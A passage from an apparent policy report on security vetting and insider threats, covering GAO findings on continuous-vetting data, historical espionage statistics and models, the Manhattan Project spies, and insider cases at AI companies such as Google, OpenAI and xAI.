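| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Top Secret decisions completed, contractors | 839 | 142 |
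| General Services Administration | Clearances awaiting a decision, government staff | 2 | 34 |
| Energy | Secret reinvestigations decided, government staff | 28 | 53 |

At least some of these errors came from confusion over definitions. For example, officials at the geospatial agency included decisions on continuous vetting alerts, which ODNI's instructions leave out. GAO could not check whether the case records were correct, so a figure that passed the audit could still be wrong.

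From 2020 to 2024, DCSA miscalculated its processing times, and the council published the results. DCSA dropped the slowest tenth of cases separately at each stage, when it should have selected the fastest 90% once, by total time. This made every stage look faster than it was. DCSA says it has used the correct method since October 2024, so the processing times for 2026 should not contain this mistake.

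GAO tested two measures of how quickly agencies deal with alerts, and 12 of the 13 figures it examined were inaccurate or missing. One measure was the average time an agency takes to remove someone's access after a validated alert points to an imminent threat. Six of the seven agencies had not supplied this average, and DCSA officials said their computer systems do not record it. GAO did not test the number of alerts, so the audit does not disprove the rate of 1.13 alerts per hundred people.

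That missing figure would be among the most useful to an AI developer, because an insider could copy a set of model weights between the alert and the loss of access.

The Performance Accountability Council accepted that such gaps "undermine the credibility of agency data" and said that ODNI would address GAO's recommendations. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (2026) reports that by July ODNI had carried out only one of the 14 priority recommendations GAO had identified in May 2025, and that the reliability of clearance data was still a concern.

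### What a real measure would need

People who use the system are moderately positive about it. In GAO's survey, 51% of 45 agencies said the reforms had improved their ability to manage risk when bringing in new staff, and many valued the up-to-date information from continuous vetting. Among contractors, an estimated 22% saw an improvement and 45% saw no change. These opinions are about a wider set of reforms than continuous vetting alone, and an agency that receives more alerts may feel safer whether or not it has stopped anyone.

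The figures published by DCSA and the council count the records that vetting found, and none of them includes a count of the insiders it missed. The government would need that count to learn whether vetting stops insiders. It could list every enrolled person whom investigators later confirmed as a spy, leaker or saboteur, however they were caught, and check whether vetting had raised a concern before the harm began. If vetting had flagged eight of 40 such people in time, it would have caught 20%. The true share would be lower, because the list would leave out insiders whom nobody has discovered.

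The government would also need to record when each event happened, when it entered a database, when the alert arrived, and when the person lost access. Those dates would distinguish delays in police or credit records from delays at DCSA. Recording the outcome of each alert would show how many innocent people the checks flagged and how much work each useful alert required.

Even with good records, there would be too few confirmed spies for precise statistics. Officials could get faster answers by inserting fictional arrests, debts and trips for volunteers into the data the checks use, then measuring how many produce an alert and how long an agency takes to respond. This would show how well the system handles spies who leave such records, though not whether real spies leave them.

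A fair test of the programme would need a comparison group. Because agencies have enrolled staff in stages, researchers could compare people already enrolled with similar people still waiting, and see whether serious misconduct was discovered sooner or happened less often. It is largely too late to do this for national security staff, but it is still possible for low-risk workers, whom the government plans to start enrolling in 2027. However, these workers have less to steal, and fewer foreign services are likely to approach them.

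None of the official figures measures deterrence, but such a comparison might reveal some. If fewer enrolled people committed serious offences, fear of discovery could be one reason. A rise in self-reporting after enrolment would be another clue, because people who expect a check to find their debt have more reason to report it first.

When GAO examined ODNI's work, ODNI officials said they used the data they collected to assess progress only on speed. GAO also found the government's overall goal, to "establish and maintain a trusted workforce", too broad to judge whether it had been met. In her February testimony, Czyz said GAO expected to publish two reviews of continuous vetting in autumn 2026, one on the intelligence agencies and one on the executive branch as a whole.

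## What past spies and leakers with clearances show

Histories of known spies can show how many had passed a background investigation, what was happening in their lives, and how investigators found them. These histories start with people who did harm or tried to, whereas official figures count the alerts that vetting produces.

The most systematic research comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). The Defense Department set it up in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a navy radioman who had spied for the Soviet Union for about 20 years. Its fourth report on the subject, Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covers 209 people.

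Herbig relied on public sources such as newspapers, biographies and court papers. She counted failed attempts as well as successful ones, and included some people who escaped conviction because they defected, died or received immunity. Most of the 209 had passed secrets to a foreign government or tried to, but they also include leakers to the press, unregistered foreign agents, and people who broke export controls or stole trade secrets for a foreign state. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, used a wider definition and identified 1,485 spies between 1990 and 2019. His total is much larger partly because it includes commercial crimes such as the theft of trade secrets.

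### Clearances, volunteers and long careers

Herbig groups the 209 by when they began spying:

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 75% | 68% | 55% |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Money was the main or only motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties were the main or only motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
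| Disgruntlement was the main or only motive | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Of the 209, 138 (about two-thirds) held a clearance when they began. People who spy need access to something worth passing on, and the government gives that access mainly to people with clearances, so the high share does not mean that clearances are useless. After 1990, 37 known offenders with clearances began, fewer than two a year from a cleared population of millions. Vetting may have kept the number low, or nearly all of those millions may have been loyal anyway. Some spies may also remain undiscovered.

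Another 62 people had no clearance when they began. Of these, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access to classified information, and 16 passed only unclassified information. Five stole classified material, including Randy Jeffries, a messenger at a transcription company that handled secret testimony for Congress. Ten relied on what they remembered from earlier access. One was Robert Hoffman, a navy technician who retired in 2011 and wrote out secrets about submarine operations for a supposed Russian contact who was working for the FBI. Former employees of an AI developer could likewise disclose algorithmic secrets from memory after the company had stopped vetting them.

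Hoffman's case is also some evidence for checks on travel. The FBI began following him after he visited Belarus, while he still had access to secrets, and boasted online about the trip. Continuous vetting now covers foreign travel, though Herbig does not say how the FBI learned of his trip.

Most spies approached the buyer themselves. Of the 207 people for whom Herbig knows how the spying began, 120 volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and friends or relatives recruited 30. A security programme that watched only for foreign recruiters would have missed most of these spies, at least at the start.

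Herbig finds it "heartening" that fewer of the later spies spied for five years or more. Some of the decline may only reflect the study's end date of 2015, since someone who started in 2012 and stayed hidden for 20 years could not appear in it. Marta Velazquez, a lawyer for several federal agencies, became a Cuban agent in 1983, and the public learned of her case only in 2013.

### Motives and money trouble

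Continuous vetting checks records that are best suited to finding people who spy for money, but money has become less dominant as a motive. Since 1990, divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as putting another country or cause before the United States, have been almost as common a motive as money. Part of this change comes from Herbig's wider definition of espionage, which added more leakers and foreign agents. Motives are hard to judge from press reports, especially when the spy's own account is the only evidence. Coercion is also among the motives, though it is difficult to detect from public sources.

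The case of Walter Kendall Myers shows how little a financial check may find. He worked for the State Department with a Top Secret clearance and, with his wife Gwendolyn, spied for Cuba for about 30 years without payment. Myers came from a wealthy family, which explained his expensive flat and small yacht.

Later cases are just as varied. Korbein Schultz, an army intelligence analyst, took bribes from someone he believed had ties to the Chinese government, according to the Justice Department. Henry Frese of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) gave secrets to two journalists in 2018 and 2019, and the Justice Department's *Former DIA Analyst Sentenced for Leaking Classified Information to Journalists* attributes this to personal gain. Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist at the same agency, offered secrets to a friendly government because he disagreed with the Trump administration's values,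 according to The Record's *US military IT specialist arrested for allegedly trying to leak secrets*. A credit check might have helped identify Schultz, but there is less reason to think it would have helped identify Frese or Laatsch.

Money trouble is the most common personal problem in Herbig's data. Sources described 68 of the 209 people (33%) as struggling with debt before they began spying. While spying, 44 people (21%) showed wealth they could not explain. Twenty had marital problems, 19 were going through a separation or divorce, and seven had lost a relative or close friend. These are minimum figures because the sources often omit private matters.

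Just over half of the spies who began after 1990 were at least 40 years old, compared with 24% of those who began in the 1980s. Herbig does not give their length of service, but their ages suggest that many had passed their first background investigation long before they started spying.

### The critical path

A debt or a divorce does not by itself turn anyone into a spy. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, set out how personal problems and bad management can combine to produce one. Their model has four stages:

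1. An employee has predispositions, such as a serious drinking problem, a history of breaking rules, great difficulty getting on with others, or ties to a hostile group.
2. Stressors add pressure. They may be personal, professional or financial, and even a welcome change such as a marriage can be stressful.
3. The employee shows concerning behaviour, such as angry disputes, security violations or unreported foreign travel.
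4. The organisation responds badly, either by ignoring the behaviour or by handling it so harshly that it makes the employee more dangerous.

The risk rises as these factors accumulate, roughly in that order. Shaw and Sellers stress that few employees go through all four stages and that help from a manager or other good influences can take someone off the path before they do harm.

The model has been applied to Chelsea Manning, the army analyst who gave a huge collection of classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010. Manning had long-standing psychological difficulties and connections to hackers, and had been through family upheaval, bullying and job losses. The army reprimanded her for posting a video from inside a secure facility, and she later reacted violently to criticism of her performance. The army ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge her and professionals' advice against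 deploying her. After the violent episode, it took away her weapon but let her keep her access to secrets.

The fourth stage may be the most useful part of the model because it concerns something the employer controls. Shaw and Sellers cite research that attributed more than 80% of sabotage incidents against critical computer systems to dismissed employees. Dismissing an employee may therefore increase the danger if the employer fails to remove their access or treats them with contempt.

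The evidence for the earlier stages is weaker. In one study of 24 convicted spies, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. An unpublished 2010 analysis found that 78% of the insiders it examined had at least one negative event at work before contacting a foreign government, and 92% had one before handing over secrets. But a negative event could be a poor performance review, a stressful workplace or a conflict with a colleague, and most loyal employees could probably report at least one of these.

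Shaw and Sellers go too far when they write that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." Once someone has betrayed an employer, investigators can nearly always find something in their past that looks like poor adjustment. They are more cautious about prediction, which they say is "not well established". The article's most defensible use is to help security staff decide how seriously to take a person who has already attracted concern. Continuous vetting could supply some of the information, such as arrests and debts, but most of the third stage and all of the fourth take place inside the organisation.

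### How investigators found them

Surveillance and tips account for 154 of the 258 methods of detection in Herbig's sources, or about three-fifths. The rest include confessions, telephone taps, attempts to sell secrets, and suspicious polygraph results. Her list has no entry for routine background reinvestigations. This is weak evidence against reinvestigations, because the government often hides how it caught a spy, and surveillance has to start with an earlier clue. The study also ended before continuous vetting covered most people with clearances.

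The table compares seven well-known cases:

| Person and employer | Time before detection | Warning signs | Likely record for continuous vetting | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames, CIA | Nearly 9 years | Heavy drinking, sudden wealth | Yes: alcohol offences and large cash transactions | A search for the cause of lost Soviet sources, then his finances |
| Robert Hanssen, FBI | About 21 years, with breaks | Break-in to a supervisor's computer, unexplained cash | Possibly some bank deposits | A file from a Russian source |
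| Ana Montes, DIA | About 17 years | Strong political views, odd behaviour at work | Probably none | Intelligence about an unidentified Cuban agent |
| Edward Snowden, National Security Agency (NSA) contractor | Less than a year | Dispute with managers, mass downloading | Probably none | He identified himself |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard | About a year | Repeatedly reading secrets unrelated to his job | None for the main sign | Documents spread online |
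| Asif Rahman, CIA | Several months | None publicly known | None publicly known | Documents appeared online |
| Nathan Laatsch, DIA | Less than a month after his offer | None publicly known | None publicly known | A tip to the FBI |

Ames is the best example of a spy whom modern financial checks might have caught early. He began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and became a millionaire. He bought a house for $540,000 without a mortgage, and banks reported several of his large cash transactions to the Treasury. Continuous vetting now includes suspicious transactions, so an alert might have reached the CIA within months. But a colleague reported his new wealth to the CIA in 1989, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. An earlier alert would have helped only if the CIA had pursued it more urgently than it pursued the colleague's report.

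Hanssen started spying in 1979, and the FBI caught him only in 2001. His brother-in-law, who also worked for the bureau, had raised suspicions in 1990, but nobody investigated them properly. Hanssen later broke into a supervisor's computer, and his superiors accepted his explanation. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2003 that he avoided detection for so long more because of the FBI's weak internal security than because of any unusual skill.

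Montes, the DIA's leading analyst on Cuba, would have been much harder to find in official records because she spied out of conviction and lived within her salary. Shaw and Sellers mention that she alienated colleagues and once walked out of a Pentagon meeting during a crisis, but plenty of loyal analysts are difficult to work with. In 1996 a colleague reported a suspicion about her, but an investigator interviewed her and found no reason to continue. Four years later, the investigator heard that the FBI was looking for a Cuban agent and remembered the interview, so the colleague's report did eventually help to identify her.

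The leakers in the table moved much faster. A House committee reported in 2016 that Snowden began downloading documents in bulk about two weeks after a dispute with managers in the summer of 2012, although he rejects the committee's account of his motives. Rahman leaked for months in 2024 before documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran appeared online. Jareh Dalke, who is not in the table, took secrets from an NSA job that lasted less than four weeks, then tried to sell them to Russia, according to the Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 21 Years in Prison*. Continuous vetting might catch a spy like Ames in the third year of a nine-year career, but it has very little time to catch someone like Dalke.

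Laatsch's case went best for the government. He had worked for the DIA since 2019 and held a Top Secret clearance. The FBI received a tip in March 2025, the month he allegedly made his offer, and an undercover agent posed as the foreign official, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information* and Newsday's *US government employee charged with trying to give classified information*. The FBI arrested him that May, and he had pleaded guilty by late August 2026, JNS reported. ClearanceJobs, citing the Washington Post, names Germany as the country he approached. Nothing made public suggests that vetting helped catch him.

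Laatsch worked in the DIA's Insider Threat Division, which is meant to detect employees who leak or spy. A similar team at an AI developer would need access to sensitive information about staff and systems, so someone outside the team would need to monitor its members.

### Spies at the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the nearest precedent for a rushed research programme that relied on many foreign-born scientists. At least three people at its Los Alamos laboratory gave information to the Soviet Union: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass. They began spying before 1947, so Herbig's study does not include them.

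The army required questionnaires and fingerprints, and checked names against FBI and military intelligence files, but its security officers could be overruled. In July 1943, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, ordered a clearance for Robert Oppenheimer, who was already running Los Alamos. Security officers had objected because Oppenheimer had communist friends and relatives, but Groves considered him essential. Most historians do not believe that Oppenheimer spied, so following the officers' advice would probably have deprived the project of its scientific leader without removing a spy.

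British officials made a similar judgement about Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. They had received reports about his politics but saw no sign that he was still active, and the British bomb programme needed him. He began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941. When he came to the United States with a British team at the end of 1943, American officials accepted Britain's assurances about him and did not fully investigate him themselves.

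Greenglass was an army machinist from New York who had belonged to the Young Communist League. His wife recruited him in 1944 on behalf of her brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. A closer look at his politics and family could have raised concerns before he reached Los Alamos.

Hall would have been the hardest to stop. He was also born in New York, joined the laboratory as an 18-year-old physicist, and within a year had offered its secrets to the Soviet Union on his own initiative. A check might have turned up left-wing student politics, but it could not have found a plan to spy, because he seems to have formed one after he arrived.

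A ban on foreign-born scientists would have excluded Fuchs, probably the most valuable of the three spies, but not Hall or Greenglass. It would also have excluded Hans Bethe and Enrico Fermi, two of the project's most important physicists. Stricter limits on access could have reduced what Fuchs learned without excluding anyone. Groves wanted scientists to know only what their tasks required, but Oppenheimer argued that the work would go faster if they discussed problems across the laboratory. That openness helped the bomb project, but it also helped Fuchs spy on it.

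Investigators identified the spies too late to protect the design. Decoded Soviet messages led them to Fuchs in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950. His confession helped them find his courier, who led them to Greenglass. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb based closely on the American one. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, partly because the decoded messages were too secret to use in court.

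Fuchs and Hall found it easier to justify spying for the Soviet Union because it was an American ally during the war and many Western intellectuals admired it. An AI researcher today may have no comparable attachment to a rival state, but could still decide, as Hall did, that no single country should control such a powerful technology.

### Hindsight and loyal colleagues

All these histories leave out spies who were never caught. Nowrasteh concedes in a Cato Institute post that he "undoubtedly missed a few" even among those convicted. Careless people are probably overrepresented among known cases. In the 1980s, for example, many young servicemen tried to sell secrets and failed, often after contacting embassies that the FBI was watching. Spies who remain hidden probably show fewer warning signs, so a check that would have caught half of the known spies might catch a much smaller share of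 all spies.

A database of offenders is also biased in the other direction, because it omits anyone whom vetting turned away or deterred before they could spy. Edward Buchanan, an air force trainee, came close to being such a case. In 1985 he offered secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union before he had any, and he planned to start spying as soon as his clearance came through, but investigators caught him first.

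The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. In Herbig's data, 33% of spies had trouble with debt. If 33% of loyal employees do too, debt doesn't help tell the two groups apart. If only 5% do, spies are more than six times as likely to have trouble with debt, and a credit check is worth having. Herbig doesn't report the figure for loyal employees, and the studies that Shaw and Sellers cite are mainly about offenders. This largely explains why Martin, in his RUSI commentary, found so little solid evidence about warning signs.

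Hindsight also biases accounts of spies. After an arrest, reporters and investigators ask about the spy's drinking, marriage and quarrels, and they find far more than they would if they asked about a colleague. A better study would match each spy with several loyal colleagues of similar age, job and clearance. Researchers would then compare only records made before the arrest, without knowing which person was the spy. Government agencies hold the necessary files, at least for people who had clearances.

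Defenders of the case histories can reply that some warning signs were much more specific than a divorce or a debt, and that colleagues saw them at the time. Teixeira's supervisors noticed more than once that he was looking at intelligence he did not need, and told him to stop. Investigating someone who keeps doing this is justified even without a statistical study. The Air Force's inspector general found in 2023 that several people in Teixeira's unit knew about his behaviour and failed to report it properly. A proper report could have ended the leak months earlier.

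Research on other insiders supports this reply. In a study of attacks on computer systems in banking and finance, which Shaw and Sellers cite, someone else knew about the insider's plans, intentions or activities in 31% of cases, most often a co-worker. A 2006 comparison of spies and computer saboteurs, which Herbig summarises, found that organisations had often ignored or missed rule violations.

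Official records can also contain warning signs that employers and clearance authorities never see. Aaron Alexis, a defence contractor's employee who killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, had passed repeated background investigations. Shaw and Sellers report that police records described his violence and psychiatric problems, but neither his employer nor the clearance authorities had obtained them, because no court had convicted him. Continuous vetting that covers arrests should do better in a case like this, if local police share their records.

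Colleagues are often reluctant to report what they see. In a 1994 poll for PERSEREC, Americans were evenly divided on whether to report a colleague's security violation at once or first advise the colleague to stop. PERSEREC described actual reporting as extremely rare, even though the rules required it. In later focus groups, employees said they would report behaviour that was clearly serious and connected to security, such as keeping classified papers at home, but were less willing to report a colleague's drinking or marriage problems. People do not always act as they predict in a focus group, but the distinction is sensible, because far more loyal employees drink too much than take secret papers home.

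Acting on every suspicion would also cause problems. The published cases include the colleague who was right about Montes, but not the colleagues who reported an innocent person because of an accent, a foreign spouse or a bad temper. Until somebody counts those reports too, the famous cases can show that organisations ignored good warnings, but not how many mistaken warnings they would have had to investigate to find the good ones.

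## Insider cases at AI companies

Few insider cases at AI companies have become public, and the two best documented are still before the courts. The main questions in each case are whether an investigation before hiring would have found anything, whether a check of official records during employment would have raised an alert in time, and what exposed the person. The answers rest partly on unproven claims. An indictment gives only the prosecutors' account, and a judge has overturned half of the jury's verdict in the most important conviction so far.

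### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him in 2019, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He wrote software that helped graphics processors (GPUs) run AI work efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him authorised access to confidential designs for the chips and the systems that manage them.

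The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) sets out the prosecutors' version of what followed:

| Date | What Ding did | What Google did or knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account | Did not notice |
| June 2022 | Received emails from the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, who offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month | Did not know |
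| October 2022 to March 2023 | Stayed in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf | Did not know of his link to Rongshu |
| May 2023 | Stopped uploading, and by the end of the month was running his own Chinese start-up, Zhisuan | Did not know |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | Learned of it five weeks later |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files to a second personal account | Detected the upload |
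| 8 December 2023 | Told an investigator that the files were a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted all copies | Did not find the earlier uploads |
| 14 December 2023 | Booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | Did not know |
| 26 December 2023 | Resigned | Received his resignation |
| 29 December 2023 | | Learned of the Beijing pitch, locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads |

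According to the indictment, Ding began stealing in May 2022 and received a job offer weeks later. Axios incorrectly reported that he began in 2021, shortly after the offer. He may have had earlier contact with Rongshu, but based on the dates alone, the offer did not prompt the theft.

He took specifications for two versions of Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, along with details of Google's GPU systems and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges did not involve model weights. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files. In a second indictment in February 2025, they raised the figure to more than 1,000, according to the US Department of Justice. At trial, they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

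The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Both offences can cover the same theft. To prove trade secret theft, prosecutors had to show that Ding meant to benefit someone other than Google. To prove economic espionage, they had to show that he knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He found too little evidence that Ding had the Chinese government in mind during the theft, which ran from May 2022 to April 2023. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application for a government talent programme in Shanghai, but he applied in late 2023.

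Ding's seven trade-secret convictions stand, though he is appealing. On 1 September Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine reported as $2,500 in Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and as $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. In October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The courts have so far found that Ding stole to build a business, but have not found that he worked for a state.

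Nothing public about Ding's earlier life suggests that an investigation in 2019 would have stopped him. A rule that staff must hold clearances would have kept him out, because the government normally grants them only to citizens and Ding became a permanent resident only in 2021. But it would have done so because of his citizenship rather than anything an investigator had discovered, and it would also have excluded many honest engineers.

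Record checks during Ding's employment had one good chance of catching him, when he spent almost five months in China. An alert about foreign travel could have prompted somebody to ask what he was doing there. He had already been uploading files for five months when he left for China, and according to the indictment at least one of the trade secrets was already in his account. Questions in late 2022 might still have prevented the later uploads. But he might have given a plausible answer about family, and a long visit to one's home country is weak evidence of wrongdoing. His arrangements with Rongshu and Zhisuan were a stronger warning sign, but they were outside the American police, credit and travel records that continuous vetting mostly relies on.

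They were hardly secret, however. According to The Wire China, Ding gave a talk in Beijing with a slide claiming he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms on such a scale. Google learned of the talk 35 days later, but prosecutors do not explain how.

Google already had the records it needed to catch Ding. It logged file transfers, compared employees' badge locations with their login locations, and limited network access for staff who travelled to China. Ding got round the file-transfer logging by pasting the contents of files into the notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. He got round the badge check with a colleague's help. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reports that investigators reviewing camera footage saw another employee scanning Ding's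 badge at the office while he was in China. Mint describes this person as an intern. Whatever the intern had been told, the request was odd enough to mention to a manager.

Google made its most damaging mistake on 8 December. It had caught an employee, Ding, uploading confidential files, and it accepted his signed assurance without finding his earlier uploads. When it searched his history three weeks later, it found them at once. According to the evidence at trial, Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did so after signing the assurance and before Google's search.

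### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. On 30 September 2026 colleagues found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. The company concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days.

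The room had no camera at the time, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), but cameras elsewhere had recorded Alfozan near it almost a dozen times that month. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to understand the device and identify who had planted it. On 5 October, according to the criminal complaint, Alfozan entered the room and looked behind the television. He also left a bag in another room that day, and security staff who opened it found his identification and a second, similar recorder. The FBI arrested him four days later, and OpenAI dismissed him.

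Prosecutors charged him with one offence, illegally intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. His trial is due to begin in January 2027, though his lawyers want a delay.

The prosecutors' other allegations go much further than the charge. They say Alfozan used an internal AI tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives met. According to a court filing described in a Reuters report that NDTV carried, he also searched for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and for which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. In the same filing, prosecutors say he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. They also point to a chatbot account linked to his wife that someone used to ask how to build and hide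 a remotely accessible recorder.

Prosecutors say Alfozan had booked his family one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. After his arrest, his wife and baby left without him. Prosecutors also say the Saudi government paid for the original tickets and a member of the Saudi military booked the replacements. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, the defence answered that the member of the military is a brother-in-law and that Alfozan's wife left because of a visa problem.

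Prosecutors have not alleged that Alfozan worked for a foreign intelligence service. In November they told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." At the same hearing a prosecutor said that investigators had recovered 540 recordings, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. In early December prosecutors asked the court to jail him again because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His lawyer replied that he had obeyed every condition of his release, according to Focal News'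 *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

Even if every allegation is true, checks before hiring would probably have achieved little. The events prosecutors describe took place about 14 months after Alfozan joined, and neither prosecutors nor OpenAI has mentioned anything in his past that should have worried an employer. OpenAI has not said what checks it made.

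Police and credit records would not have helped either, because the alleged warning signs were conversations with a prince, questions typed into a company tool and prompts on a spouse's account. A duty to report foreign job offers, like the one in government, would at least have forced Alfozan to either disclose the offer or break a rule. The tickets might have stood out, but the flight was two weeks after the recorder was installed.

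If he did it, a colleague exposed him by finding the recorder behind a television. The discovery seems to have taken two days, but it took longer if some of the recordings were made before 28 September. EFE's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) reports that dozens of them date from meetings that month. The questions to the internal tool were the earliest sign OpenAI had, and nothing public suggests that anyone had noticed them before the recorder was found.

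A case at Twitter is a proven example of recruitment by Saudi Arabia. In 2019 prosecutors charged two employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with using their access to collect private information about critics of the Saudi government. The Saudi government had allegedly rewarded the men with hundreds of thousands of dollars and, in one case, a luxury watch, according to FOX59's *Two former Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2019). A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and he received 42 months in prison. Alzabarah was believed to be in Saudi Arabia when the charges became public. A financial check might find payments that large if they pass through an account it covers. Abouammo was an American citizen and Alzabarah a Saudi, so a check that concentrated on foreign staff would have missed Abouammo. Twitter said at the time that it restricted sensitive account information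 to "trained and vetted" employees.

### Leaving for a rival

AI secrets most often leave a company with an employee who has found another job. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of files from an internal server before he left and later became an executive at Uber. He pleaded guilty to one count of stealing a trade secret, prosecutors dropped the other 32 charges, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. According to the US Department of Justice, the judge called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021.

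Elon Musk's company xAI described a similar case when it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. It claimed that Li had copied confidential files about its Grok models to a personal device around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI, then renamed files and deleted logs to hide this. It also said he had just sold about $7 million of xAI shares. These are xAI's claims in a civil suit, which requires less evidence to file than a criminal charge. OpenAI and Apple have also fought in court over claims that departing employees took confidential files, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint.

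Vetting is of little help here. Li had no known history that would have put off an employer, and investigators do not look for ambition to work for a competitor. His share sale illustrates another problem with importing government rules. The government requires people with Top Secret access to report unusual windfalls, but at a successful AI company a large windfall may only mean that the company has let its staff sell shares. An engineer who has taken a bribe will be hard to pick out if hundreds of colleagues become rich in the same month.

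According to xAI, it discovered the copying after Li had resigned, when it reviewed activity on his work laptop. Ding and Levandowski also copied files shortly before they left. A company could therefore review the logs of anyone with sensitive access on the day they resign, before their access ends, and investigate any unusual transfer from the previous months. This would miss someone who memorised a method and took no files. It would also be too late to protect model weights that the person had already passed on, though it might stop them from leaving the country with the files.

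### Planted applicants from North Korea

Vetting before hiring should work best against planted applicants, but prosecutions of North Korean remote workers show that it can fail at the first step, establishing who the applicant is.

In this scheme, a programmer, usually in China or Russia, applies for a remote job under the identity of a real American. An accomplice in the United States receives the employer's laptop, plugs it in at home and installs software that lets the programmer control it from abroad. The programmer then appears to the employer to be logging in from an American suburb. Investigators call a house with many such machines a "laptop farm". Most of the workers want the wages, which go largely to the North Korean government, but some have also stolen data or demanded a ransom for it.

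Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona and helped North Koreans get jobs at 309 American companies under 68 stolen identities. The scheme brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. A month earlier the Justice Department had announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states. In one of the schemes it charged that summer, a worker had allegedly obtained export-controlled technical data from a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who ran a website that supplied false identities to such workers, pleaded guilty in November 2025 and received a five-year sentence in February 2026.

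Prosecutors left most of the employers unnamed, so it is unclear whether a leading AI developer was among them. KnowBe4, a security training company, gave the best account of how the checks failed. In July 2024 it described how it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its own AI team. The applicant took part in four video interviews and resembled the AI-altered photograph on his application. A background check found no problems because he had used the identity of a real American with a clean record.

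Continuous vetting would have had the same weakness, because automated checks on a stolen identity return the records of the victim, who may have a clean history. Some victims found that the tax authorities thought they had earned wages from companies they had never heard of, but that kind of discovery takes months. KnowBe4 caught its new engineer almost immediately because his laptop began loading malicious software as soon as he had it, and security staff cut the machine off in under half an hour. A worker who had waited before loading malicious software would have gone undetected for longer.

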